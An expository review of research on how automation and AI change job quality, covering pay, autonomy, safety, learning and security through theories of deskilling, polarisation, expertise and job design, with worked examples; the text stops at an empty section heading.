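# Job Quality Under Automation: Pay, Control, Safety, Learning and Security

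## What makes a job good and how technology changes it

Job quality means the features of a job that affect the worker's well-being. Pay is the most familiar, but a well-paid job can still wear someone out, teach them nothing, or leave them unsure whether it will exist next year. Automation can change job quality without changing the number of jobs, which is what debate about automation tends to focus on. For example, a firm can bring in a new system and keep every employee, but change almost everything about their working day.

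Five features cover most of what researchers measure about job quality. Pay is what the worker earns. Control, or autonomy, is the worker's say over which tasks to do, how to do them, in what order and at what pace. Safety is protection from physical and mental harm. Learning is the chance to use skills and gain new ones. Security is the prospect that the job and its income will last.

### Measuring the job or asking about satisfaction

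The obvious way to judge a job is to ask the person doing it. IZA World of Labor's *What makes a good job?*, a review of the economic research, makes a fair case for this. Nobody has to decide in advance what matters, because each worker weighs that privately. The answers are also informative, since satisfied workers are less likely to quit.

Job satisfaction depends on the worker as well as the job. Rohenkohl and Clarke (2023), in *What do we know about automation at work and workers' wellbeing?*, note that people may report high satisfaction in jobs that are very stressful or badly paid. Someone who expected worse, or who has no better offer, can rate a poor job highly. This is a serious problem for studying technology. If a warehouse installs a system that sets the pace of work, staff may get used to it and become more satisfied again, even though the system still sets the same pace. Some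 of the unhappiest workers will also have left. Rohenkohl and Clarke point out that researchers who survey a workplace after a technology arrives usually miss the people who lost their jobs or chose to leave, and so get too positive a picture.

Most official measurement therefore starts from the job's characteristics. Eurofound's *Job quality*, a page from the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, defines the term by how far those characteristics support health, well-being and the ability to keep working over time. Researchers use well-being to decide which features of a job to measure, then measure those features. The OECD guidelines (2017) recommend attributes that a third party could evaluate, even when the information comes from workers' own reports. An observer could in principle check a worker's answer to "Can you change the order of your tasks?" but not to "Are you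 happy with your job?"

Satisfaction remains useful as a cross-check. If it falls while every measured feature holds steady, the list is probably missing something.

### Seven dimensions and five features

Eurofound sorts the features of a job into seven dimensions, each with its own index. They map onto the five features only roughly.

| Eurofound's dimension | What it covers | Feature |
|---|---|---|
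| Earnings | Income from the job, how predictable it is, whether it seems fair | Pay |
| Prospects | Risk of job loss, type of contract, chances of promotion | Security |
| Skills and discretion | Training, learning on the job, say over tasks and methods | Learning and control |
| Working time | Length and timing of hours, ability to take time off | Control, and safety where hours are long |
| Work intensity | Speed, deadlines, interruptions, emotional load | Safety, and control over pace |
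| Social environment | Support from colleagues and managers, bullying, abuse | Safety |
| Physical environment | Noise, chemicals, heavy loads, posture | Safety |

The skills and discretion dimension most needs splitting, because skills and discretion can change in opposite directions. According to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, access to training has improved while workers' ability to influence how their workplace runs has declined. Safety, by contrast, groups together very different harms, such as a chemical burn and a week of abusive customers. Support from colleagues fits least well into a single category, because it both protects people from harm and helps them learn.

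### Demands, resources and strain

To explain why some combinations of job features do much more damage than others, researchers divide the features into demands and resources. Job demands, such as pace, workload and emotional effort, put strain on workers, while job resources, such as autonomy, support and the use of skills, help them cope. The idea goes back to a model of demands and control that Karasek published in 1979 and that Demerouti and colleagues extended in 2001.

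Demands are not bad in themselves. Economics Observatory's *Beyond wages* observes that having nothing to do at work is boring and unsatisfying, and that the worst combination is very high work intensity with low autonomy. Workers with some autonomy can respond to a bad hour by changing the order of their tasks or taking a break.

A job is strained when its demands exceed its resources. Eurofound's *Job quality is pivotal in addressing today’s workplace and societal challenges* (2023) measures strain in the agency's 2021 survey by counting how many of six demands, including physical risks, work intensity and job insecurity, and how many of eight resources apply to each employee. A job is extremely strained if the demands are more than double the resources, such as five demands and two resources. By this measure, 70% of EU workers did not have strained jobs in 2021. An OECD working paper,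 *The relationship between quality of the working environment, workers’ health and well-being*, applied a similar method to data from 2010 and 2015 and found that, on average across 28 countries, about a third of employees were strained and close to a tenth were heavily strained.

Counting treats every demand as equal, so a job that loses heavy lifting but gains constant time pressure keeps the same score. Eurofound's 2021 list does not include pay, so no wage rise can move a job out of the strained group.

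### Three routes from technology to a job

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and a new technology usually takes over or changes some of them rather than replacing the whole job. *The impact of AI on the nature and quality of jobs*, Nurski and Hoffmann's review for the think tank Bruegel, adds a distinction from organisation theory between a job's breadth and its depth. Breadth is the range of production tasks a person carries out, and depth is how much of the planning, checking and choice of method the person also controls. A job that is too narrow is repetitive, and one that is too shallow leaves the worker unable to fix problems, but too much breadth or depth can overload people.

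The first route is automation, in which a machine or program does a task that a person did before. Its effect on job quality depends on which tasks are left for the worker. According to the OECD, AI may improve jobs by taking over dangerous tasks, or it may worsen them by confining workers to a shrinking set of simpler tasks and pushing down their wages. Nurski and Hoffmann write that when a program takes over the tedious tasks, the remaining work is more interesting and makes better use of skill, but workers lose the mental rest that easy tasks gave them. They add that workers find it exhausting to monitor a program that has taken over the engaging tasks.

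The second route is augmentation, in which a machine or program helps a person who still does the task. Whether a change counts as augmentation or automation depends largely on how narrowly the task is defined. A program that drafts replies to customers automates drafting but augments the broader job of dealing with customers.

The third route is through management. Algorithmic management is software that does part of a manager's work, such as allocating tasks, setting hours or monitoring performance. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) measures these functions but notes that there are others. Nurski and Hoffmann also include software that instructs people how to do the work or coordinates tasks between them. The worker's own production tasks may stay the same, but the job loses depth because someone or something else now decides how and when to do them.

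The same equipment can serve more than one of these purposes, so knowing which product a firm has bought is little help in judging how it affects jobs. Nurski and Hoffmann give the example of a head-worn display. It increases wearers' autonomy and use of skill if it supplies information and leaves decisions to them, but it reduces their autonomy if the employer uses its live connection to watch them and prescribe each step.

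### Exposure and adoption

Much research on AI and work relies on estimates of exposure, meaning how far a technology could do an occupation's tasks, rather than on observing products in use. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) follows the common rule that a task is exposed if access to a current AI system could cut the time it takes by at least half at equal quality. An occupation's score is the sum of its tasks' scores, each weighted by its share of working time. If the exposed tasks fill 60% of the week and count in full, the occupation scores 0.6. Tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software or image recognition get a partial score, which researchers set by judgement because no data determine it.

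Adoption is actual use by a firm or a worker. Exposure predicts adoption well but far from perfectly. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) finds that 12% of workers across 35 European countries used generative AI for their job in 2024, ranging from under 3% to about a quarter by country. Among workers in similarly exposed occupations, those with more education and more say in workplace decisions were more likely to use it. Adoption is also growing quickly. In American surveys that Henseke cites, the share using generative AI at work rose from 26% in late 2024 to 43% in early 2026.

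Measures of exposure to AI do not fully agree either. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compares eleven of them across 22 occupational groups. The measures built from Anthropic's usage data rank the groups in much the same order, with correlations above 0.85. Their correlations with measures from Microsoft, OpenAI and a population survey are lower, from 0.43 to 0.79. How a study sorts workers by exposure can therefore depend on which measure it uses.

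Even a perfect exposure score would not measure job quality. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) compared exposure with working conditions in 754 American occupations and found that the more exposed ones already tend to have fewer hazards, less dirt and less monotony. Much of that pattern weakens when the comparison controls for physical demands, required preparation and wages. Yu notes that a tool can shorten a task without changing the noise, the dangerous machinery or the restrictions on decisions.

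### A worked example: the call-centre agent

Suppose a call-centre agent spends 400 minutes a day on the phone. She takes 40 easy calls about passwords and delivery dates, which last four minutes each, and 20 hard calls about disputed bills and complaints, which last twelve minutes each. The company then installs a chatbot that handles all the easy calls, and she spends the same 400 minutes on about 33 hard ones.

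Her wage does not change. The work is more varied, and she makes more decisions herself because the script covers few of the hard cases. But she used to get an average of two easy calls, or eight minutes of lighter work, between hard calls, and now the hard calls come one after another. Easy calls also took up 160 of every 400 minutes, so if the public rings as often as before, the centre needs only 60 agents instead of 100. If the company stops hiring but dismisses nobody, scores out of ten, where higher is better for the worker, might look like this.

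| Feature | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5 | 5 | Same wage |
| Control | 3 | 5 | More decisions outside the script |
| Safety | 6 | 3 | No recovery time between hard calls |
| Learning | 4 | 7 | More varied and difficult problems |
| Security | 6 | 4 | The centre needs fewer agents |
| Average | 4.8 | 4.8 | |

This job's average score has not changed, although four of its five features have moved by two or three points. This is roughly why Eurofound publishes seven indices and no total. Its *Jobs, jobs, jobs* explains that there are trade-offs between the dimensions and that they do not necessarily move together. The European Trade Union Institute's *Job quality in turbulent times* (2023) gives an overall score as well as its six components. A single index is poorly suited to finding out how a chatbot changed a job, but it has other uses. Researchers cited by Economics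 Observatory used one to show that the gap in well-being between Europeans in middling jobs and those in the worst tenth is about as large as the gap between people in good and bad general health.

The average also depends on the weights, which are one fifth for each feature. If safety and security get 30% each, pay 20%, and control and learning 10% each, the job's score falls from 5.3 to 4.3. Surveys of what workers value are another possible source of weights. In an international survey that IZA World of Labor describes, 50–60% of respondents rated job security and interesting work as very important, compared with about 30% for autonomy and 20% for high income. If those shares are used as weights, with interesting work standing in for learning, the score for the agent's job rises from 4.6 to 5.3. It rises because the survey's list of eight job aspects didn't include danger or exhaustion,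 so the lost recovery time gets no weight. Eurofound's 2024 survey did include a safe working environment, which ranked among the aspects that most workers put first.

Other methods weight the features of a job differently. IZA World of Labor reports that satisfaction with job security is the best predictor of who quits, while relations at work and job content correlate most strongly with overall satisfaction. It seems better to report the features separately and let readers apply their own weights.

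The table leaves out one loss. New recruits used to start on the easy calls and work up to the hard ones, but that route into the job has closed. The agent's scores cover only people who already have the job, so they leave out the school-leaver the centre would otherwise have hired.

Real jobs can also be good in some ways and bad in others. In research described in the University of Warwick's *Dr Sangwoo Lee’s new publication on AI, organisational control and job quality*, Lee found that workers who used AI under little algorithmic control earned 21 percentage points more relative to national medians and kept their autonomy. But they had the worst working-time quality of any group, which Lee attributes to pressure for faster turnaround.

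### Which evidence answers which question

No single kind of evidence would capture everything that happened to the invented agent. Payroll records would show a steady wage and a halt in hiring, but not the missing eight minutes, which only the agent or someone sitting beside her could report. The OECD guidelines favor surveys over administrative records for measuring the working environment, because records usually lack detail and may reflect official procedures instead of what workers experience. Records are better for measuring pay and employment, since they can follow people after they leave the firm.

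| Kind of evidence | Question it answers best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace trials, including staggered rollouts in which groups get a tool at different dates | Did the tool cause a change for the people who got it? | Often too short to show effects on careers or hiring |
| Learning experiments | Do people gain or lose skill when AI helps them? | Tasks may be unlike a real job |
| Injury records | Do more or fewer people get hurt after machines arrive? | Little on stress, and some injuries go unreported |
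| Payroll and employment records | What happens to pay, and who gets hired or leaves? | Almost nothing on control or work intensity |
| Surveys of workers | How common are particular conditions, and which occur together? | Weak on cause, and silent on people who have left |
| Case studies | Why does the same system turn out differently in different workplaces? | Hard to know how typical the case is |
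| Comparisons of firms and countries | Does it matter how much say workers have when technology comes in? | Firms and countries differ in many other ways |

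## Hypotheses about skill, pay and control

After the chatbot in the call-centre example took over the easy calls, the agent's job could change in several ways. The company might write scripts for the hard calls too and hire lower-paid people to read them. It might train its agents to settle disputes on their own authority. Or it might have to raise the wage because few applicants can handle the hard calls. Social scientists have argued since at least the 1950s about which outcome is normal, and they disagree as much about what employers want as about what machines can do.

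Some of the confusion comes from the word "skill", which can mean what a job requires or what a person can do. When a machinist starts watching an automatic lathe instead, his job requires less skill, but for a while he remains as skilled as before. Most of the theories below concern what the job requires.

### Deskilling

Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) makes the best-known case that employers use management and machinery to lower the skill that jobs require. It starts from the premise that a wage buys a worker's time, not a fixed amount of work, so the employer still has to get the work done in that time. This is difficult when workers understand the job better than the manager does, because they can then decide how fast it goes.

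His main evidence is the career of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who developed "scientific management" from the 1880s. As a foreman at the Midvale Steel Company, Taylor found that his men had agreed among themselves how quickly each job should go, and he admitted that together they knew ten times as much about the work as he did. He proposed to collect their knowledge, turn it into rules and keep the rules in a planning office. Each worker would then get instructions, usually written, that fixed the method and time for every task.

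Taylor applied this even to metal cutting, where a lathe operator had to weigh twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut. Over twenty-six years he ran at least 30,000 tests to find the best combinations, and he put the results on a slide rule. Machinists then had to follow the slide rule instead of their own judgement. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution. It doesn't require any particular machine, though machinery gives employers another way to achieve it.

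The employer gains control of the pace and also saves on wages. The English mathematician Charles Babbage published the principle behind this saving in 1832. Suppose a product takes one hour of skilled work, worth $40, and three hours of simple work, worth $15 an hour. A craftsman who does all of it earns the skilled rate for all four hours, which costs the employer $160. If the employer splits the job between a skilled worker and a labourer, the same work costs $85. Taylor wrote openly that his system would reach its full potential only when nearly all the machines were run by operators of "smaller calibre and attainments", who were therefore cheaper.

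Workers do not necessarily lose pay at once. At Bethlehem Steel, Taylor raised the amount of pig iron a labourer loaded each day from 12½ to 47½ tons, and the labourer's daily pay from $1.15 to $1.85. By Taylor's own account, only about one man in eight in the original gang was physically capable of loading that much. Braverman argues that such pay premiums disappear once other employers impose the same pace.

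If Braverman is right, a job that a firm reorganises or automates should require less training, its decisions should move to managers or technical staff, and its pay should gradually fall relative to other work. He would be wrong if the firms with the most advanced equipment usually left the planning to operators and trained them for longer.

Braverman thought that automatic machinery could let a small group of workers run a whole factory, provided they had an engineer's command of it and shared the routine work among themselves. Critics' charge that he was nostalgic for craft work is therefore weak, and Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had already answered it in his introduction.

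A more serious objection is that Braverman may have counted the skill that old jobs lost and neglected the skill that new jobs required. His own figures partly support this objection, since the number of American engineers, scientists and technicians rose from at most 80,000 in 1900 to about 2.5 million in 1970. Braverman replies that they were still only about 3% of the workforce, and that employers were dividing up engineering as they had other work. Engineers' salaries fell by a third relative to factory wages between 1929 and 1954. His reply is reasonable for engineers, but it explains less about nursing, teaching and the other skilled occupations that also grew.

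### Upskilling

Braverman was arguing against the prevailing view of the 1950s and 1960s, that new technology requires more skill and responsibility from workers. The most careful version of that view is the sociologist Robert Blauner's *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), which compared printing, textiles, car-making and chemicals. Blauner's concept of alienation included powerlessness, meaninglessness, isolation and a lack of involvement in the work. He found little of it among printers, who still worked as craftsmen, and most of it on the car assembly line. It was low again in the chemical plants, where machinery did the repetitive handling and operators looked after a whole process, moved around freely and largely set their own pace. Blauner concluded that alienation had risen with mechanisation and was now falling with automation.

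Daniel Bell's *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) makes the argument for the whole economy. As machines take over the production of goods, employment moves into services, and the professional and technical occupations that depend on theoretical knowledge grow fastest. Because Bell's argument is about the mix of occupations, the average job could require more skill even if every factory job required less. With this composition effect, Bell and Braverman could both be partly right. Braverman relies on Marx, but Adler's *Marx, Machines, and Skill* discusses two accounts in Marx's work, one based on deskilling and another that is more complex.

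James Bright of Harvard Business School had already studied how skill changed in highly automated factories, and his findings count against the optimistic view that automation raises it. *Automation and Management* (1958) divides production into 17 levels of mechanization, from bare hands and hand tools to equipment that measures its own output and corrects itself. Operators needed more skill as mechanization rose through the early levels, where they guided powered tools, but less as machines took over the guiding and later the correcting.

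Blauner argued that alienation rises and then falls as automation increases, and Bright argued the same about skill. Together, their curves imply that jobs in the most automated plants are good but undemanding. Both can be right about the same control room, where an operator may have plenty of control, being free to walk about and choose when to check the dials, while using little skill and learning nothing new.

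Many firms set wages by job evaluation, which scores a job on what it requires. According to Unterberger's *Automation and Job Evaluation Techniques*, Bright also warned that this method would often rate an automated job as worth less than the one it replaced. A firm that followed the method would then have to explain to its workers why newer machinery meant lower pay.

Blauner is right only if workers in the most automated plants have more say over their work than those on assembly lines. Bell's hypothesis requires that occupations needing long training grow as a share of employment, and that the people in them use that training. This last condition is the hardest to check, because job titles and years of schooling describe people better than they describe work. Braverman noticed that the same experts who claimed that jobs needed more education also reported that workers were bored. Bell's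 defenders can answer that his claim concerns the mix of occupations, so a factory that simplifies its jobs does not refute it, but they still need a measure of skill that does not simply count diplomas.

### Polarisation

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed sorting tasks by whether a programmer could write explicit rules for them. They called tasks that could be reduced to rules routine, such as bookkeeping and repetitive assembly. Computers replace people in routine tasks, help people who solve problems or persuade others, and have little effect on manual work that needs constant adjustment, such as cleaning. Many routine tasks were in clerical and factory jobs in the middle of the pay scale, so cheap computing should reduce the share of workers in middle-paid jobs and increase the share in low-paid and high-paid ones.

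IZA World of Labor's *How is new technology changing job design?* extends this to control and learning. Once a firm has optimised and codified most of a process, workers have little left to discover. Managers make the decisions, and workers do the few repetitive tasks that are still too expensive to automate. Where technology helps people with tasks that nobody can codify, firms tend to let them develop and test their own ideas. Jobs in the middle of the labour market should therefore become fewer and duller. They may also stop leading to promotion, because people who never work on the assembly line do not gain the experience that makes a good supervisor.

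The theory that computers reduce the demand for routine work would fail if job losses followed education instead of routineness, with the least-schooled workers losing most whatever their tasks. Employment in routine occupations has fallen substantially in rich countries, which fits the theory. The evidence on pay fits less well, because lower demand should also reduce wages for routine work, and they have not fallen consistently.

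Machine learning poses a different problem for the theory, because it lets computers do tasks whose rules nobody can write down. The 2003 paper listed medical diagnosis and legal writing among the nonroutine tasks. IZA World of Labor reports that the best image classifiers passed the human benchmark of 94.9% in a 2017 test and reached 98.8% by January 2021, and it forecasts that machines will replace people in most prediction tasks. Economists can keep the theory by moving the boundary between what machines can and cannot do, but if they have to move it every time machines improve, the theory does little to help predict whose job will change next.

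### Removing expert or inexpert tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that, for pay, it matters less how many tasks a machine takes over than whether it takes over the expert ones. In lecture slides from 2026, they compare American crossing guards, whose median earnings are $36,370, with air traffic controllers, whose median earnings are $137,380. Both jobs involve preventing collisions, but few people can do the controller's job.

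The model assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can also do the easier ones, but not the reverse, and that each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that haven't been automated. If a machine takes over the hardest task, people with less expertise can enter the occupation, which pushes wages down and employment up. If it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones. Their work is then more valuable and fewer people qualify for it, so wages rise and employment falls.

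Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did much routine work that computers took over, but the two occupations then fared differently, as the model predicts. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, which took more training than the counting and stocking they kept.

| American occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
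|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, using a measure of expertise that did not depend on anyone's opinion of a job. They scored the words in official task descriptions, counting a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and belongs predictably to one field. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify lost and new tasks. Wages fell, relative to other occupations, where expert tasks disappeared or inexpert ones were added, and rose where inexpert tasks disappeared or expert ones were added. Employment moved in the opposite direction. The number of tasks had a separate effect, with employment growing in occupations that gained tasks and shrinking in those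 that lost them.

Taxi drivers are another case. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson as saying that detailed knowledge of local streets used to set good drivers apart. Satellite navigation made that knowledge much less scarce. The call-centre agent is in the opposite position, because the chatbot took over the calls that needed little expertise. If the theory is right, her pay should eventually rise, and fewer people should be able to get a job like hers.

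Firms may instead have employed fewer accounting clerks because they needed only a limited amount of bookkeeping and each clerk could now do more of it. Autor and Thompson accept that this explanation is plausible, and they exclude it from their model only by assuming that demand for a service grows strongly when its price falls. Still, limited demand for bookkeeping would not easily explain why the remaining clerks earned more.

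A harder problem in judging job quality is that all these figures are averages for occupations. If the less expert clerks leave, average pay rises even when nobody gets a raise. Only records that follow individual people can separate raises from changes in who holds the job.

The assumption that a job's tasks cannot be split also conflicts with Braverman's use of Babbage, in which employers save money by splitting jobs so that nobody earns a skilled wage for simple work. Autor and Thompson defend the assumption with the example of travel expenses. Professionals file their own claims, although the work is far below their pay grade, because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. That seems right for expenses but not for much factory work, so the effect of automation on pay may depend on how cheaply the employer can split up the remaining tasks.

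In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to make many people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable. They also expect it to let more workers, with suitable training, enter fields such as health care and law.

### The tasks that are left over

In the expertise model, the workers who stay can do the hard tasks that remain. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gives reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers of such systems automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, often with little thought about whether it makes a sensible job. The operator usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails.

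Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making them write down the readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is worse because something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day, yet his skill has declined over months of watching. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and in few steps, while one who is out of practice makes it swing back and forth and then cannot tell whether the fault or his own corrections caused the swings. He also lacks a feel for what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to get this, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to prepare.

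This deskills the worker as well as the job. Bainbridge thought the loss would not show at first, because the people watching the automated plants of her day had once run them by hand. Their successors would not have that experience. She also wrote that the job becomes "very boring but very responsible". Workers who have lost the skilled part of the job may insist on keeping the skilled wage as the last sign of their former status. At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

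If she is right, people who mainly monitor should handle a failure worse than people who operate by hand, and the gap should grow the longer they go without practice. Experiments on skill loss can test this fairly directly.

To train operators better, Bainbridge suggests letting them run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulators. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Better automation also makes failures rarer, which gives operators less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend her idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design. A 2017 review of the legacy of Bainbridge's paper, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, concludes that the ironies she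 described remain unresolved.

Bainbridge's argument is weaker where a plant can shut itself down safely, as she recommends wherever that is simple, because nobody has to step in. It is strongest where the process has to keep going, as with an aircraft in flight. A related problem can arise without any emergency. In the model in *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026), workers learn by doing, so using AI makes them more productive today but can slow the growth of their skill. The economy can end up with one group of experts and another that depends entirely on AI.

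### Design choice

Hands-on periods and simulators are choices about how to arrange a job, and the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff put such choices at the centre of *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). She did part of her research in paper mills that were moving to computer control. Operators who used to judge the pulp by its look and feel now sat in a control room reading figures. The computers did the old work and also produced the first continuous record of how the mill was running. Zuboff called doing the old work "automating" and coined the word "informating" for producing the new record.

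If a mill's managers give that record to the operators and teach them to interpret it, the operators learn how the whole process works and can improve it. If managers keep it for themselves, they use it to supervise the operators, who are left pressing buttons. Under this hypothesis, the same system will produce good jobs in one workplace and bad jobs in another, depending on who gets the information and the authority to act on it. The hypothesis would be wrong if jobs changed in much the same way wherever the system was installed.

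The idea has lasted. In a volume for the US National Research Council, *Emerging Technologies in Work Design* (Attewell, Huey and colleagues, 1995) treats job design as a condition for getting the promised productivity out of new technology. *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (Conversable Economist, 2026) quotes a recent version of it from Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable.

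Knowing that managers have a choice does not tell us what they will choose. Braverman wrote that machinery has a host of possibilities and that employers systematically thwart many of them. He and Zuboff differ less about technology than about whether employers have any reason to choose the better job. Zuboff argued that firms that keep operators ignorant waste what could be learned from the computers. If so, the better choice should pay for itself, and it is odd that firms would need persuading to make it.

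### When adequate work becomes cheap

*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) gives one reason a firm might choose the worse job even though the better one creates more value. In the model, a firm hires one worker, who can work hard or do just enough. Hard work always succeeds, and doing just enough succeeds with probability *q*. The firm can see whether the work succeeded, but it cannot base pay on how hard the worker tried or fine the worker for failing.

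Write *c*<sub>H</sub> and *c*<sub>L</sub> for what high and low effort cost the worker, and *w* for the payment on success. A worker who tries hard ends up with *w* − *c*<sub>H</sub>, and one who coasts gets *qw* − *c*<sub>L</sub> on average. Trying hard is worthwhile only if

*w* ≥ (*c*<sub>H</sub> − *c*<sub>L</sub>) / (1 − *q*).

AI makes both careful and low-effort work easier, but the authors assume that the effect is larger for low-effort work. A chatbot can produce a passable report in seconds, while checking that report properly still takes most of an afternoon. The difference in effort widens, so the firm has to pay workers more to get them to work carefully.

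Suppose success is worth 15 to the firm and low effort succeeds 60% of the time. Before AI, high effort costs the worker 6 and low effort costs 3. With AI, these costs fall to 5 and 1. The worker's outside option (the value of not taking this job) is zero. A good job pays enough for high effort. A bad job pays a flat wage that just covers low effort, and the firm accepts some failures.

| | Before AI | With AI |
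|---|---|---|
| Payment needed for high effort | 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 | 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 |
| Firm's profit from the good job | 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Firm's profit from the bad job | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Total surplus from the good job | 15 − 6 = 9 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| Total surplus from the bad job | 9 − 3 = 6 | 9 − 1 = 8 |

The firm switches to the bad job and gains 0.5. The worker's surplus, after allowing for effort, falls from 1.5 to zero. Total surplus falls from 9 to 8, although AI could have raised it to 10.

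Better alternatives for the worker change the result, as the same numbers show.

| Worker's outside option | Job with AI | Firm's profit | Worker's gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bad | 7.5 → 8 | 1.5 → 0 |
| 1 | Bad | 7.5 → 7 | 1.5 → 1 |
| 2 | Bad | 7 → 6 | 2 → 2 |
| 3.5 | Good | 5.5 → 5 | 3.5 → 5 |
| 4.5 | Good | 4.5 → 5 | 4.5 → 5 |

With an outside option of 1, both sides lose from AI, but Fahn and colleagues argue that the firm often cannot prevent its use. For a given pay scheme, every worker is better off using a chatbot, and managers find this hard to detect. They cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms bought official subscriptions, while workers at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work.

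They then let the outside option depend on the labour market. When good jobs become less profitable, firms advertise fewer vacancies. Unemployed workers take longer to find work, which lowers the outside option and pushes more firms towards bad jobs. Total employment can fall too. In this model, unemployment benefits help keep good jobs viable because they raise the outside option.

Fahn and colleagues describe the result as a form of deskilling driven by incentives, in which the job loses skill. The worker may keep the same tasks but exercises less judgement and has less responsibility for quality. The bad job is also easier, which Braverman would not have expected. The theory predicts that performance pay will shrink for workers with poor alternatives, even where their tasks have not changed, and that differences in performance and pay within the job will narrow.

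The model's conclusion depends heavily on its assumption about effort. The supporting evidence comes from experiments in writing and customer support in which AI helped the weaker workers most. But those experiments compare less able people with more able ones, while the model compares the same person coasting and trying. AI might also make effort easier to observe. If the firm in the example could pay for effort directly, it would keep the good job, pay a wage of 5 and make a profit of 10. The worker would still only break even and would be monitored more closely.

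### The cost of being replaceable

A machine may affect a job even if the firm never buys it. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) models workers who care about pay, producing something useful, and knowing that their own performance made a difference. A machine that could do the same task doesn't make the work less useful, but it reduces the difference the worker makes.

Suppose a translator could earn $20 an hour elsewhere but accepts $17 because knowing that the translation depends on her is worth $3 an hour to her. A machine would cost $18 an hour to run, so the firm employs her. Then a developer shows that the machine can translate just as well, and the value she puts on her contribution drops to $1 an hour. She now wants $19 to stay, so the machine is cheaper.

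The developer can charge up to a dollar an hour for access, and all of it comes from the meaning that the invention removed. The invention is profitable even though it raises the cost of the work from $17 an hour, after allowing for the worker's satisfaction in it, to $18. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans adds that a developer may gain from publicising the machine before licensing it, since publicity makes human work less attractive without improving the machine.

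Who bears the loss depends on whether the wage can adjust. If pay adjusts fully, the employer has to compensate workers for a less meaningful job. If an existing contract fixes the wage, the worker bears the loss, up to the point where she would rather leave. Researchers can therefore misjudge job quality if they look only at pay. At a firm where the machine is still too expensive, for example, the translator's wage would rise from $17 to $19, and someone who saw only the payroll records would think her job had improved.

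To test the idea, researchers could show some workers a convincing demonstration of a machine doing their job and see whether they then ask for more money to do the same task. Those workers may also fear losing their jobs and ask for more for that reason, so a good test would have to guarantee their employment first. It is also unclear how many people value their work for its meaning, since those who work mainly for the money have little meaning to lose.

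### Predictions for the five features

Several of these theories barely address safety, so some entries in the safety column are inferences from the theory's mechanism. A dash means the theory gives no clear prediction.

| Hypothesis | Pay | Control | Safety | Learning | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Falls relative to other work | Moves to managers and planners | Worse, as the pace rises | Job requires less skill and training | Worse, as workers are easier to replace |
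| Upskilling | Rises with the skill required | Rises in the most automated plants | Better, with less heavy and repetitive work | Job requires more skill and training | Better for workers with long training |
| Polarisation | Rises at the top, weak in the middle | Low in the remaining routine jobs | – | Fewer middle jobs in which to gain experience | Worse in routine jobs |
| Expertise, when expert tasks go | Falls | – | – | Job requires less expertise | More jobs, but more competition for them |
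| Expertise, when inexpert tasks go | Rises | – | – | Job requires more expertise | Fewer jobs, for fewer qualified people |
| Leftover tasks | May stay high although the job requires less skill | Little until something fails | Worse, from boredom and failed take-overs | Workers lose skill without practice | – |
| Design choice | Depends on the employer | Rises if workers get the information and authority | Depends on the employer | Rises if workers learn to interpret the data | Depends on the employer |
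| Cheap adequate work | Falls where workers have poor alternatives | Falls, as the firm narrows the role | Possibly better, as effort falls | Less use of judgement | Can worsen as vacancies fall |
| Replaceability | Rises if wages adjust | – | Well-being falls if wages do not adjust | – | Worse, as the human job costs more to fill |

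## Trials of AI assistants in workplaces

These hypotheses differ on how a new tool changes a job. The most direct way to test them is to give the tool to some workers and not to others. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets it, so the two groups should differ on average only in having the tool. Any later gap between them is the tool's effect, apart from chance variation.

In a staggered rollout, managers usually decide who gets the tool first and may start with their best staff, so researchers compare how much each group's speed changes instead of how fast each group works. If the early group speeds up by more than the waiting group over the same months, they attribute the difference to the tool. This works only if both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Researchers can check whether the groups improved at similar rates before the rollout, but they have to assume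 that this would have continued without the tool.

The comparison between workers with and without the tool ends when the last group gets it, often within months, so it rarely covers effects on careers. Both groups also work for the same employer. If the firm responds to the tool by hiring fewer people or raising everyone's targets, the change affects both groups and does not show up in the comparison.

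### Why output comes first

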